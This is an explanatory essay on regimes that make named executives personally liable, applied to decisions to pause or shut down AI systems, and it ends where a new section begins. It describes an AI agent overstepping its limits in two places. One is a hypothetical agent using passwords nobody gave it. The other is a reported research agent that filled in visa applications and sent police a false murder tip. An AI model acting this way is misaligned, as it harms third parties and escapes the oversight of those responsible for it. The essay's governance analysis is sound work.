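# Personally accountable executives and the decision to stop an AI system

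## Why stop decisions are put off, and the idea of naming one person

A named-executive regime is a law or rule that makes an identified individual personally answerable for a defined area of a company's activity, while the company remains answerable too. The best-known examples, from finance and accounting, are the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), which has covered banks since March 2016, and the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to sign personally for their company's accounts. For AI, such a regime is mainly of interest for how it would affect halt decisions, meaning decisions to pause, withdraw or shut down a system that is running or about to be released. People often defer these decisions, either by putting them off or by leaving them to someone else.

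### A model that nobody stops

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells an AI model that works as an agent, carrying out office tasks for several thousand businesses with little supervision. On a Monday, the developer's monitoring software flags eleven sessions in which the agent used passwords that nobody had given it. The product head sees that no customer has complained and assumes that the safety team will speak up if the matter is serious. The safety head thinks it may well be serious but can only recommend a withdrawal, and wants another week of tests so that the recommendation will be accepted. The cloud company that hosts the model could cut it off within the hour, but its managers assume that the developer understands the model better than they do, and a wrongful cut-off would breach their contract. An official at the regulator has the legal power to order a shutdown, but has only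 a two-paragraph notice of the problem and a promise that the developer's own assessment will follow. By the next Monday, the number of flagged sessions has reached sixty, and the model is still running even though nobody has decided to keep it running.

Computing suppliers and government officials could realistically have a say in stopping a model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, an early proposal for handling dangerous models after release, point out that suppliers of computing power may have unique leverage over a shutdown. Members of the US Congress have proposed giving officials the power to stop models too. One bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models (Stan,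 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Four separate causes of deferral are at work in the case, and naming a person does something different to each.

One cause is that nobody knows whose decision it is. Each of the four can see three others who might act, a setting that psychologists associate with the bystander effect. AI makes the confusion worse because many people design, train, evaluate and deploy a single system. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) discusses this as the problem of "many hands". O'Brien and colleagues recommend giving the whole response to incidents one clear owner, with a written plan that specifies who may decide what. Naming one person removes this cause, at least inside the company.

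The safety head, by contrast, knows about the danger but lacks the authority to stop the system. If the product head still has that authority, naming the safety head in a document only gives the company someone to blame. The company can either transfer the authority to the safety head or name whoever already has it, though that person may know much less about the danger.

Stopping a system can also hurt the developer's business. Withdrawing a model can break customers' products, send those customers to a competitor, and expose the developer to legal claims if its contracts do not allow for a withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues list all of these harms and add that a cautious company may suffer them while less cautious rivals gain. Naming an executive does not reduce these harms, but a regime can attach a personal penalty to a missed halt (failing to stop a system that proves dangerous), so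 that the executive also risks something by waiting. The executive will still weigh that penalty against the consequences of a false halt (stopping a system that proves safe).

Last, the evidence is uncertain. Eleven strange sessions could be the first sign of something serious or a fault in the logging. If the threshold for an alarm is too low, staff learn to ignore alarms and the company pulls models needlessly, but if it is too high, the company may miss a catastrophe. Naming one accountable person doesn't supply the missing facts, though it may give that person a reason to look for them. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes an internal research agent at Anthropic that had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The company apparently found out only months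 later, while combing through old logs. An executive personally answerable for that agent would have had a motive to get the logs read sooner, although critics of personal liability fear it would give executives a motive to leave logs unread.

### What follows from having a single decider

Logic partly determines how far naming one person can fix unclear ownership. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) represent a decision as a tree of moves. The parties act in turn, each sees every earlier move, and each path ends in one outcome. A party is responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path to it, that party could have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused when two or more parties are responsible for the same outcome.

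In the invented case, the product head, the cloud host and the regulator can each halt the model or pass, and it keeps running only if all three pass. If that happens, all three are responsible for not halting it, because any one of them could have done so alone. The safety head, who can only recommend a withdrawal, is not responsible in this sense. Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure can avoid this diffusion of responsibility only if every path through it reaches a point where one party alone can bring about any of the possible outcomes. They call this an elected dictatorship. With only two parties, one of them must hold that power from the start.

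However, someone can have full power over a decision and still share responsibility for it. Under the US Constitution, Congress can by itself either kill a bill or pass it over the President's veto. Yet when Congress fails to override a veto, both Congress and the President are responsible for the bill's death, because either could have made it law. Similarly, a developer's named executive may have full power over the model while the cloud host and the regulator can also shut it down. If nobody does, they all share responsibility. A law can still name one of them as the person who must answer for the missed halt, but the others also had the power to stop the model.

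The theorem does not cover simultaneous votes, and Naumov and Tao note that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion without any dictator. It also assumes that everyone sees what everyone else has done, but the four people in the case do not. Finally, it concerns who could have acted otherwise and does not predict who will act.

Taking away everyone else's power to stop the system would be unwise anyway, since the one person who still had it may be asleep or wrong. On Toyota's production lines, any worker can stop the line by pulling the Andon cord, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI developers consider sharing authority in a similar way. This is compatible with naming one executive if a worried engineer can start a temporary pause without anyone's permission and the executive alone decides whether the system resumes. If every path ends with that executive's decision, including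 the one on which nobody starts a pause, the executive alone is responsible for the result in Naumov and Tao's sense.

### The diagnosis from British banking

The modern case for naming individuals owes much to the financial crisis. British taxpayers' cash outlay on bank rescues had peaked at £133 billion, and regulators had penalised very few senior bankers. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, made up of members of both Houses, tried to explain why in *Changing banking for good* (2013).

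The Commission concluded that top bankers had escaped "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The ignorance was not always accidental, because executives knew that nobody would punish them for what they could not see. Those who plainly had known said that everyone had been party to the decision. The Commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects commit the crime together. The UK already had a system for approving people in important banking jobs, but in practice it held none of them meaningfully responsible.

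The Commission therefore proposed assigning each key responsibility in a bank to a specific senior person who had formally accepted it. Boards and committees could still make decisions, and executives could still delegate tasks, but that person would remain responsible, because "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of the two UK regulators that run the SM&CR, traces the regime to this diagnosis in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020).

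The diagnosis is an incomplete guide to halt decisions because it mainly explains why regulators could punish so few people afterwards, and only partly why nobody stopped the risky business in time. Where the Commission does address timing, it found that the executives who best understood the risks were sometimes cut off from the board or lacked the status to speak up, which is similar to the safety head's position.

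Dorn (2013) disagreed with putting more weight on individuals. In *Banking culture and collective responsibility*, evidence given to the Commission before it reported, Dorn warned that tough action against people at the top could push them to avoid learning what they did not wish to know. Dorn also argued that those people may know the least anyway, and that a bank can protect everyone else by handing over a few scapegoats. Dorn accepted penalties for individuals but wanted to add collective ones, recovering pay from the colleagues and managers around a wrongdoer so that the staff who see most have a reason to intervene.

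Dorn and the Commission agree that senior people sometimes choose not to know. They disagree about whether a personal duty makes this less common or more common. The answer depends largely on how the law treats avoidable ignorance. Dorn's worry is sound if an executive can escape liability by saying "nobody told me", but ignorance no longer protects the executive if failing to find out is itself a breach. Individual and collective accountability can also coexist, and the PRA regards them as complementary.

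### Who is liable, for what, and how

When only the company is liable, it pays the penalty and the executive may lose nothing. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues that AI executives are in this position now: company penalties are "just another line item", while the people who run the companies can earn billions from a dangerous decision at no personal risk. Tsetis calls for personal liability and invests in Anthropic and xAI, two of the companies it would affect. The claim that personal exposure makes leaders willing to slow down rests on Tsetis's own experience of running Nutrafol, a supplement maker Tsetis co-founded.

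Liability can also be strict or fault-based. Strict liability makes someone responsible for harm regardless of care or intention. Kahn's example is a tiger's owner, who is liable for anyone the animal hurts even after taking precautions. Fault-based liability requires the person to have done something wrong. The usual grades of fault are negligence, roughly a lack of reasonable care that leads to foreseeable harm, and recklessness, which is disregard of a danger. Tsetis's proposal is fault-based because it targets leaders who release systems they know to be seriously risky, ignore their safety teams or deprive them of resources, or hide problems.

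Black and Kershaw (2013), in *Sanctions for Bank Directors*, describe the problems with each standard of liability when a senior banker faces a criminal charge. Under strict liability, courts are unlikely to impose harsh sentences on people who did nothing wrong, and penalties for such offences in other fields have often been negligible. Under a negligence standard, managers fear that a court will judge a reasonable risk harshly once it has gone bad. The most cautious candidates may then refuse the job and leave it to risk-takers. Negligence also compares a defendant's conduct with that of the average competitor, so a practice that the whole industry shares may not count as negligent. This could matter a great deal in AI, where only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If all of them kept their systems running despite similar warnings, an executive who did the same might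 look reasonable. A recklessness standard avoids most of these problems, but prosecutors find recklessness very hard to prove.

Sanctions come in three main forms. In a civil claim, an injured party sues for compensation. A regulator can fine a person, restrict their role or ban them from the industry (the Commission counted these among "civil" powers, a common British usage). In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must meet a higher standard of proof, and can ask for prison. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. The Commission wanted regulators to be able to fine or ban a senior banker who could not show that he or she had taken "all reasonable steps" to prevent a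 failing, and it wanted a new crime of reckless misconduct for the worst cases.

Black and Kershaw doubted that a new crime would change behaviour much. They wrote that deterrence depends on the chances that someone detects the breach, that the authorities then bring a case and that they win it, and on the consequences if they do. The three chances multiply, so if each were one in five, the executive would face a 1 in 125 risk of punishment. To someone who considers only the average loss, a £1 million fine would then be equivalent to a certain loss of £8,000.

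### The parts of a regime

A rule meant to produce timely halt decisions needs four parts. Leaving out any one of them leads to a situation much like the invented case.

| Part | What the rule has to settle | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Which person answers for which system or risk | The product head and the safety head leave the decision to each other |
| Duty | What that person must do, and how well | The executive files the alert and has done enough |
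| Authority | Power to halt without a colleague's consent | The safety head takes the blame while the model runs on |
| Sanction | What a breach costs the person | A week's revenue outweighs a duty that nobody enforces |

The Commission covered all four on paper. Authority is the easiest for companies to fake, because they can give someone a job title without giving them control over a profitable product. The Commission saw this and asked that formal responsibilities match "the realities of power and influence within a bank".

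### What different kinds of evidence can show

Nobody has yet run a named-executive regime for AI halt decisions long enough to measure the result, so the evidence comes from neighbouring fields, and each kind has limits. Researchers use mathematical models of incentives to work out what a self-interested executive would do under stated assumptions. These models are useful for finding side effects that lawmakers did not intend, but not for checking whether the assumptions are true. Experiments can test some of these assumptions. Researchers randomly assign people to be accountable or not, so they can attribute a difference in behaviour to accountability, but the participants risk little and the experiments are short.

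Surveys and interviews reach the people who live under a regime, but those people have reasons to speak well of it, especially when the regulator is asking. Enforcement records show how often individuals receive sanctions, though a short list of penalties may mean either good conduct or timid regulators. Statistical studies compare companies or executives with more and less exposure to personal liability. They have large samples and involve real stakes, but other things usually change at the same time as the law, and the outcomes they measure, such as the quality of a company's accounts, are quite different from a decision to switch something off.

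Accident cases come closest to the decision to stop an AI system, because in them a real person had the power to stop a dangerous system and either used it or did not. They are also the most biased sample, because investigators write reports about disasters but seldom about systems that were stopped in time.

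## What the UK regime and Sarbanes-Oxley require of a named executive

Britain and the United States both responded to financial scandals by making named executives responsible for parts of a company's conduct. The UK regime requires a senior manager to take reasonable care in running their part of the firm for as long as they hold the job. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief executive and finance chief each to sign a statement about the company's accounts every quarter, and they commit a crime only if they sign it knowing that the accounts are wrong.

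### How a British bank attaches a risk to a person

The SM&CR is based on the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which Parliament amended in 2013 to carry out much of what the Banking Commission had proposed. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, and the PRA, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, set the detailed requirements in their rulebooks. The regime began with banks and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019.

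Under the 2000 Act, a job is a senior management function if its holder is responsible for managing part of a firm's regulated business and that part could do serious damage to the firm or to others in the UK. The regulators list and number these functions. SMF1 is the chief executive, SMF2 the finance chief, SMF4 the chief risk officer and SMF24 the chief of operations, who is usually responsible for technology. The chairs of the board and of its main committees are also listed. SMF18, "other overall responsibility", applies to whoever runs an area that no other function covers.

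The FCA had planned guidance under which an SMF18 holder would need "equal status" to the firm's executive directors. Firms with complicated group structures objected, and the FCA dropped the phrase in its *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), though it still expects the holder to be the most senior person reporting to the board. Equal status matters for the authority to stop an AI system because a formal title would not by itself let a safety head overrule a higher-ranking product head.

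Before applying to the regulator for approval, the firm checks that its candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, and collects references from past employers. The regulator then makes its own assessment and has three months to decide. The FCA decided 94.7% of recent applications within two months, and the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) reports that the PRA's median time fell from 62 days to 28 in a year. A regulator may also approve someone for a limited period or on conditions, but it rarely does, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), because it must then issue formal notices that carry a stigma for the firm or the candidate.

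The application comes with a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the manager answers for. The regulators determine some of its contents through a list of "prescribed responsibilities", such as protecting clients' money or countering financial crime. A firm must assign each one that applies to it to a senior manager. The FCA's most important test for choosing that manager is whether he or she is the most senior person responsible for managing the area. The test is meant to stop firms from handing an awkward duty to someone junior.

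A bank must also keep a responsibilities map, a single document showing its committees, its reporting lines and which manager holds which responsibility. A supervisor can read it alongside the individual statements and look for areas that nobody has accepted or that two managers each believe the other is handling. In the invented case from the previous section, drawing up the map would have revealed the problem before any alarm went off, because the product head and the safety head would have had to agree in writing which of them could withdraw the agent.

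The UK conduct rules require most employees to act with integrity, take due care and be open with regulators. Senior managers have four further rules. They must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is effectively controlled and that it complies with regulation. If they delegate, they must choose a suitable person and supervise that person's work. They must also tell regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know, even if nobody has asked. An executive with a similar duty at an AI developer could not withhold sixty flagged sessions from regulators while waiting for a better analysis.

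Over all this sits the statutory duty of responsibility, which lets a regulator punish a senior manager for a breach by the firm.

### What a regulator must prove

A regulator has three routes to a penalty against an individual. It can show that the person broke a conduct rule, in which case the firm need not have broken anything. It can show that the person was knowingly concerned in the firm's breach, which requires evidence of what the person knew. Or it can use the duty of responsibility, for which it has to establish four things:

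1. The person was a senior manager of the firm at the time.
2. The firm broke a regulatory requirement, or went on breaking one.
3. The person was then responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
4. The person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to keep the breach from occurring or continuing.

Knowledge is not on this list, so a manager who never heard about the problem can still be at fault if a reasonable person in the same job would have found out. This largely answers Dorn's worry about chosen ignorance. The regulator only has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. A manager who disputes the outcome can take it to an independent tribunal.

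What counts as "reasonable" depends on the manager's role and the circumstances at the time. The PRA considers how long the manager had been in the role and how much time there was to act, and the FCA's guidance rules out judging a manager with hindsight. The standard is close to ordinary negligence, so it shares the weakness that Black and Kershaw saw in comparing a defendant with competitors.

The words "or continuing" in the fourth element make the duty relevant to halt decisions. Suppose a law required AI developers to prevent their agents from using passwords without permission. If the first eleven sessions were unforeseeable, no executive would be at fault on the Monday. But the breach continued, and by Wednesday the regulator could reasonably ask whether a person in charge of that agent should have paused it.

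The second element, a breach by the firm, seriously limits the duty of responsibility. If an AI system hurts people without its developer breaking any rule, the regulator could not act against the executive under a copy of the UK duty, however long the executive delayed stopping it. A legislature that wants named executives to stop dangerous systems would first have to place a duty on the company, for example to withdraw a system when certain warning signs appear.

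The possible penalties are a public reprimand, an unlimited fine, suspension or restriction of the manager's approval, and a ban from the industry. The FCA's rules forbid a firm to pay an employee's fine or insure against it, so managers must pay their own fines. Regulators have so far punished few senior managers. Most managers probably fear a ban more than a fine, since a ban would end their careers.

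### The reversed burden of proof

Parliament originally passed a much harsher rule, because the 2013 Act followed the Commission's proposal on penalties. Once a regulator had proved a breach by the bank and identified the manager responsible for the area, the manager would have been guilty of misconduct unless they satisfied the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. Lawyers called this the presumption of responsibility, and bankers complained that it made them guilty until proven innocent.

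The presumption never took effect. In October 2015, five months before the regime began, the Treasury announced that it would drop the presumption, and the Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 replaced it with the present duty. The government was about to extend the regime from banks to tens of thousands of other firms, many of them tiny, and argued that reversing the burden of proof would be disproportionate for them. Managers might also have challenged the presumption under human rights law. Critics saw the change as a concession to the banks' lobbying. Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, thought that it affected the process more than the substance.

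Bailey was right that the standard of behaviour stayed the same. The change in the burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. An executive might hear about a worrying signal by telephone, make no note and let the system run. Under the reversed burden, the lack of a record would count against the executive, who would have to explain what he or she did and why it was enough. Under current law, the regulator has to reconstruct what happened from other people's emails and then show what a reasonable executive would have done differently.

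The reversed burden would not necessarily have produced more halts. Stopping the system would have been excellent proof of reasonable steps, but so would a file containing an external review, two committee papers and a lawyer's advice to continue monitoring, and the file would have cost the company less. An executive who must prove innocence has a strong reason to create evidence, and some ways of creating it use up time when the system should be off.

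### The crime of causing a bank to fail

Section 36 of the 2013 Act created a new crime in response to the Commission's call for one. It applies to senior managers of banks, building societies and large investment firms, and carries up to seven years in prison and an unlimited fine. The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the manager took or agreed to a decision about how the business would operate, or failed to take available steps to prevent that decision. The manager must have been aware at the time that carrying out the decision might cause the institution to fail. The manager's conduct must also have fallen "far below" what one could reasonably expect of someone in that position, and carrying out the decision must have caused the failure.

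There is no public record of anyone being charged under section 36 since it came into force in March 2016. Few British banks have failed in that time. The Bank of England had to sell the UK arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC for £1 in March 2023, but its trouble started at the American parent. Even in a clearer case of bad management, prosecutors would struggle to prove causation. Banks usually fail after many decisions by many people, followed by a fall in the market, and a defendant can blame any of these. The prosecution must also prove that the defendant was aware of the risk, so a manager who was unaware of it could not be convicted, though a regulator could still fine them.

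Section 36 also leaves a less obvious gap when executives put off deciding. It covers omissions, but only a failure to prevent a *decision*. In the invented case, the agent ran for a week although nobody had decided that it should. A prosecutor working with the same wording would first have to find a decision in that week, and the defence would argue that there was none. A law aimed at failures to stop a system would need to make it an offence to leave the system running, whether or not anyone had decided to.

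### The reforms of 2026

The UK regime turned ten in 2026, and that year the Treasury and both regulators set out to halve its administrative burden while keeping individual accountability intact. They are making the changes in two phases because the second needs an Act of Parliament.

The first phase consists of rule changes that both regulators published on 22 April 2026. Most took effect on 24 April and some on 10 July. Many are minor administrative changes, such as keeping criminal record checks valid for longer. Two affect how quickly an outsider could find out who is in charge.

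One of these covers stand-ins. If a senior manager falls ill or leaves unexpectedly, someone else may do the job for a while without approval. Firms used to have twelve weeks to get a replacement approved. They now have twelve weeks to apply for approval, and the stand-in can carry on until the regulator decides, which the PRA notes may take another three months. In return, the senior manager conduct rules now bind the stand-in. Some firms had asked for more time, but the PRA refused because long gaps would weaken accountability. One respondent thought it unfair to hold a temporary appointee to the same standard as a permanent one, and the PRA replied that it already considers the length of time in the role. Three others pointed out that firms were not allowed to give stand-ins the prescribed responsibilities. The person doing the job may therefore lack part of its formal responsibility for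 up to half a year. That is tolerable in most of banking, but it would be dangerous for an AI system that might need to be stopped soon after the stand-in takes over.

The FCA also now gives firms up to six months to report changes in a manager's responsibilities, which they used to report as they happened. If several changes occur in that time, the firm need only send the latest version of the manager's statement of responsibilities. Firms must still keep a full record, so an investigator can later work out who held which responsibilities. But a supervisor who urgently needs to reach the responsible manager may have a statement that is five months out of date.

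The second phase depends on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. It had passed the Lords by mid-September and, by the end of November, had reached its committee stage in the Commons, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). It is therefore not yet law. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, goes through its effects on the 2000 Act:

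- The regulators could designate some senior management functions as "notifiable". A firm filling one of these would vet the candidate itself and inform the regulator, with no approval needed. Where the notification route exists, firms would have to use it.
- The deadline for deciding the remaining applications would fall from three months to two.
- Statements of responsibilities would no longer be a statutory requirement, and the regulators would decide in their own rules when firms must produce them and in what form.
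- The Certification Regime, under which firms vouch each year for the fitness of staff below the senior managers, would disappear from the Act.
- Firms would lose their statutory duties to train staff in the conduct rules and to report disciplinary action over breaches of them, although the regulators could write similar duties into their rulebooks.

The Bill mostly moves detail out of statute, so much depends on how the regulators use their new freedom. They published their first proposals for using it on 22 October 2026. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) announced a significant fall in the number of roles that face enhanced checks. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the proposals would end formal certification for that group and replace approval with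 notification for some senior roles at banks, insurers and the larger firms that only the FCA supervises. The FCA expects firms' annual costs under the regime to fall by £229.9 million, or about 53%, which implies that the regime now costs them about £430 million a year. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the new rules would take effect in the second half of that year if Parliament passes the Bill.

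In the insurance industry, the Lloyd's Market Association has called for earlier implementation, according to Recamara (2026) in *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that firms may appoint people whom a regulator would have blocked. A minority of respondents to HM Treasury had raised a similar concern, adding that a group's headquarters might press its UK firm to appoint someone unsuitable. EconoTimes reports that the FCA itself concedes it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent problems.

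None of this changes the core of personal liability. A manager whom the firm had only notified to the regulator would owe the same duty of responsibility as one the regulator had approved, and HM Treasury wants the regulators to be able to require approval at particular firms. But approval is the one point at which an outsider can check, before anything has gone wrong, whether the person with the title really controls the business. An AI regime modelled on the UK's post-2027 rules might leave that check to the company.

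The regime is also being extended to cryptoasset firms while it is cut back elsewhere. Simmons & Simmons report that the FCA will apply it to authorised cryptoasset firms with only minor changes, and was not persuaded by the argument that these firms are uniquely global. Exchanges and clearing houses remain outside the regime. Parliament provided for their inclusion in 2023, but HM Treasury has no plans for now to bring that provision into effect. Some opponents of including them had argued that such businesses give individuals little scope or incentive to take risks.

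### What American executives sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds brought down the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, had told Congress that he knew of nothing wrong with the accounts. The Act was meant to make that excuse harder to use, and three of its sections do so.

Section 302 requires the chief executive and the finance chief to sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report. Each states that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and confirm that they have evaluated them and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses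 and about any fraud by managers or by staff who run those controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, enforces this section through civil cases. Its rules bar executives from having someone else sign under a power of attorney.

Section 906 requires a second, shorter certificate, with criminal penalties for certifying a false report. The same two people certify that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. Someone who signs *knowing* that this is untrue faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. For someone who signs *willfully*, the maximum rises to twenty years and $5 million.

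Both grades of the offence require knowledge, but the higher one also requires that the executive act "willfully". In American criminal law, that usually means the defendant realised that the conduct was unlawful. On that reading, an executive who signs knowing that a figure is wrong commits the lesser offence, and commits the greater one if they also know that signing breaks the law. An executive who signs carelessly commits neither. American courts allow a jury to treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but the prosecution has to show that the defendant strongly suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it. Merely failing to ask does not meet that test, though it can breach the UK duty.

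If misconduct forces a company to correct its published accounts, Section 304 requires the chief executive and finance chief to repay any bonus and share-based pay they received in the twelve months after the faulty accounts appeared, along with any profits from selling the company's shares in that period. They must repay it even if they took no part in the misconduct. The SEC sought repayment from Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, without accusing him of any part in the fraud at the company. A federal court let the case proceed in 2010, and Jenkins agreed the following year to return $2.8 million. An appeals court confirmed in 2016 that the section applies to executives who were not involved in the misconduct. Only the SEC, not shareholders, can bring claims under the section.

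No chief executive can personally check the accounts of a company with forty subsidiaries, so most large companies use sub-certification to support what the chief executive and chief financial officer sign. Before each quarterly report, division heads sign internal statements that their figures are sound and that they have disclosed every problem they know of. They collect similar statements from local controllers and plant managers. Sarbanes-Oxley does not require sub-certification, but executives ask for it because it gives them grounds for believing what they sign.

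The chain is useful because it makes someone who knows about a problem either report it or lie in writing. But it also spreads responsibility out again. The chief executive signs because the division heads signed, and they signed because the controllers did. If a controller lies, everyone above can cite the signed statements to support a defence of honest belief. An AI developer could build the same structure for safety, with each team vouching for its own tests, and its named executive could end up with fifty signatures but no independent knowledge of the system.

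### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

The case against Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive tried under section 906, looked strong. Scrushy had founded HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Alabama, and ran it while its staff overstated earnings by about $2.7 billion between 1996 and 2002. He signed the new certificate in August 2002. Fifteen former HealthSouth executives pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, including all five people who had served as finance chief. Those five testified that Scrushy had known about the fraud and directed it, and one of them had worn a hidden microphone for the FBI.

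The defence argued that these witnesses had committed the fraud and hidden it from their boss, and were testifying to get shorter sentences. No document tied Scrushy directly to the false entries, and the recordings were ambiguous. On 28 June 2005, after a five-month trial, the jury acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts, including the false certification. Weston Smith, a finance chief who had signed the same kind of certificate, had already pleaded guilty, and he went to prison.

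Scrushy's case shows the difficulty with a rule that depends on knowledge, although one jury in his home town proves little about the statute in general. His signature established who was responsible, but prosecutors still had to prove what he knew, as they would for an ordinary fraud charge. A civil case, with its lower standard of proof, ended differently. In 2009, an Alabama judge hearing a claim on behalf of HealthSouth's shareholders found that Scrushy had known of the fraud and ordered him to pay $2.88 billion.

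### Liability without knowledge

US food and drug law is much stricter. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, the government can convict an executive of a crime without showing that he or she took part in the violation, knew of it or was even careless.

The doctrine goes back to *United States v. Dotterweich*, a 1943 case the Supreme Court decided five to four. Joseph Dotterweich was the president of a small company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were mislabelled or below strength. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and the Court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that the public cannot protect itself against bad medicine, and that Congress could put the risk on those who had "a responsible share" in sending it out.

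*United States v. Park* (1975) extended this to the head of a large organisation. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park about Baltimore. Park consulted the company's legal chief, learned that the vice-president in Baltimore was dealing with the problem, and believed he could do nothing more useful. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but they still found rodents and contaminated food. The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction, for which he was fined $250.

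The Court held that the government made its case by showing that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or "promptly to correct" it, and that he had not done so. An executive can raise the defense that he or she was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. Delegating the job to someone trustworthy is not a defense if the executive could see that the delegation was failing, as Park could after the problems in Philadelphia.

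Of all the rules in this section, *Park* comes closest to punishing an executive for failing to stop a system. In that case, a known danger continued while the chief executive left others to fix it. Because powerlessness is a defence, liability depends on real authority. A safety head who can only recommend a withdrawal would therefore have a good defence, but the product head, who can order one, would not.

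Penalties have stayed fairly low, which is part of why courts tolerate the doctrine. A first offence is a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg business behind a large salmonella outbreak, although they had not known the eggs were contaminated. One judge dissented, arguing that the Constitution does not permit imprisoning people for someone else's violation unless they had a guilty mind. The doctrine also depends on the underlying statute, which in this case makes it an offence to ship contaminated food regardless of intent, and there is no comparable offence of running a dangerous AI model.

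| Rule | What the authority must show about the executive | Most severe result |
|---|---|---|
| UK duty of responsibility | Did not take reasonable steps to prevent or end the firm's breach | Unlimited fine, ban from the industry |
| UK bank-failure offence | Knew of the risk and acted far below the expected standard | Seven years in prison |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 906 | Knew when signing that the report was wrong | Ten years in prison, or twenty if willful |
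| Sarbanes-Oxley section 304 | Held the post while misconduct by anyone led to corrected accounts | Repayment of a year's bonus and share profits |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Had the power to prevent or correct the violation and did not | One year in prison for a first offence |

Two of these rules, section 304 and the *Park* doctrine, apply without personal fault and carry modest penalties. The longest prison sentences require proof of a guilty mind, in line with the trade-off Black and Kershaw described.

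### Relatives of the UK regime

Four other jurisdictions have adopted versions of the British model for finance. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension trustees since March 2025, relies on pay more than on fines. Firms must hold back at least 40% of an executive's variable pay for four years, and executives who breach their own duties can lose withheld pay and be disqualified, but they cannot be fined. Under Ireland's Senior Executive Accountability Regime, which began to apply in July 2024, the High Court must confirm a sanction by the Central Bank of Ireland before it takes effect. Hong Kong's Manager-In-Charge regime, introduced in 2017, requires securities firms to name a manager for each of eight core functions, including information technology, but it creates no new liability and the regulator uses its existing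 powers. Singapore relies most on persuasion. Its central bank's guidelines, in effect since September 2021, describe the outcomes firms should achieve. Failing to follow them is not an offence, though it can lower the regulator's opinion of the firm.

### A signature and a stop

An executive who signs a certificate vouches for a state of affairs on a particular date. Everyone knows the date months ahead, so the company can schedule the checks, gather the sub-certificates and have lawyers review the wording. If the executive refuses to sign, the report is late and investors notice the same day. Because failing to sign is so visible, the law can focus on whether the executive signed honestly.

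Nobody can know in advance when an AI system will need to be halted. The warning may appear on any day, in the logs of a system that passed its last review, and no deadline obliges anyone to respond. If an executive does nothing, there is no missing form for an auditor to find. The UK duty and the *Park* doctrine suit this situation better than Sarbanes-Oxley because they apply continuously and cover failing to end something that has already gone wrong. However, they still operate after the harm, when an investigator works back to the day on which a reasonable person would have acted.

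A lawmaker could bring the two closer together by requiring the executive to sign every month that an AI system is fit to keep running. A named person would then have to decide each month to keep the system running, instead of letting it run by default. But if the first sign of trouble appeared the day after a signature, the next signature would not be due for nearly a month, and until then stopping the system would again depend on somebody choosing to do it.

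## What models of incentives predict about a liable executive

Naming an accountable executive can keep several people from each waiting for another to act. It does much less to influence an executive who would lose more by stopping a system than by leaving it on. Economists have a simple model of each problem, and together the models suggest how large a personal penalty would have to be and what would weaken its effect.

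### Waiting for someone else to act

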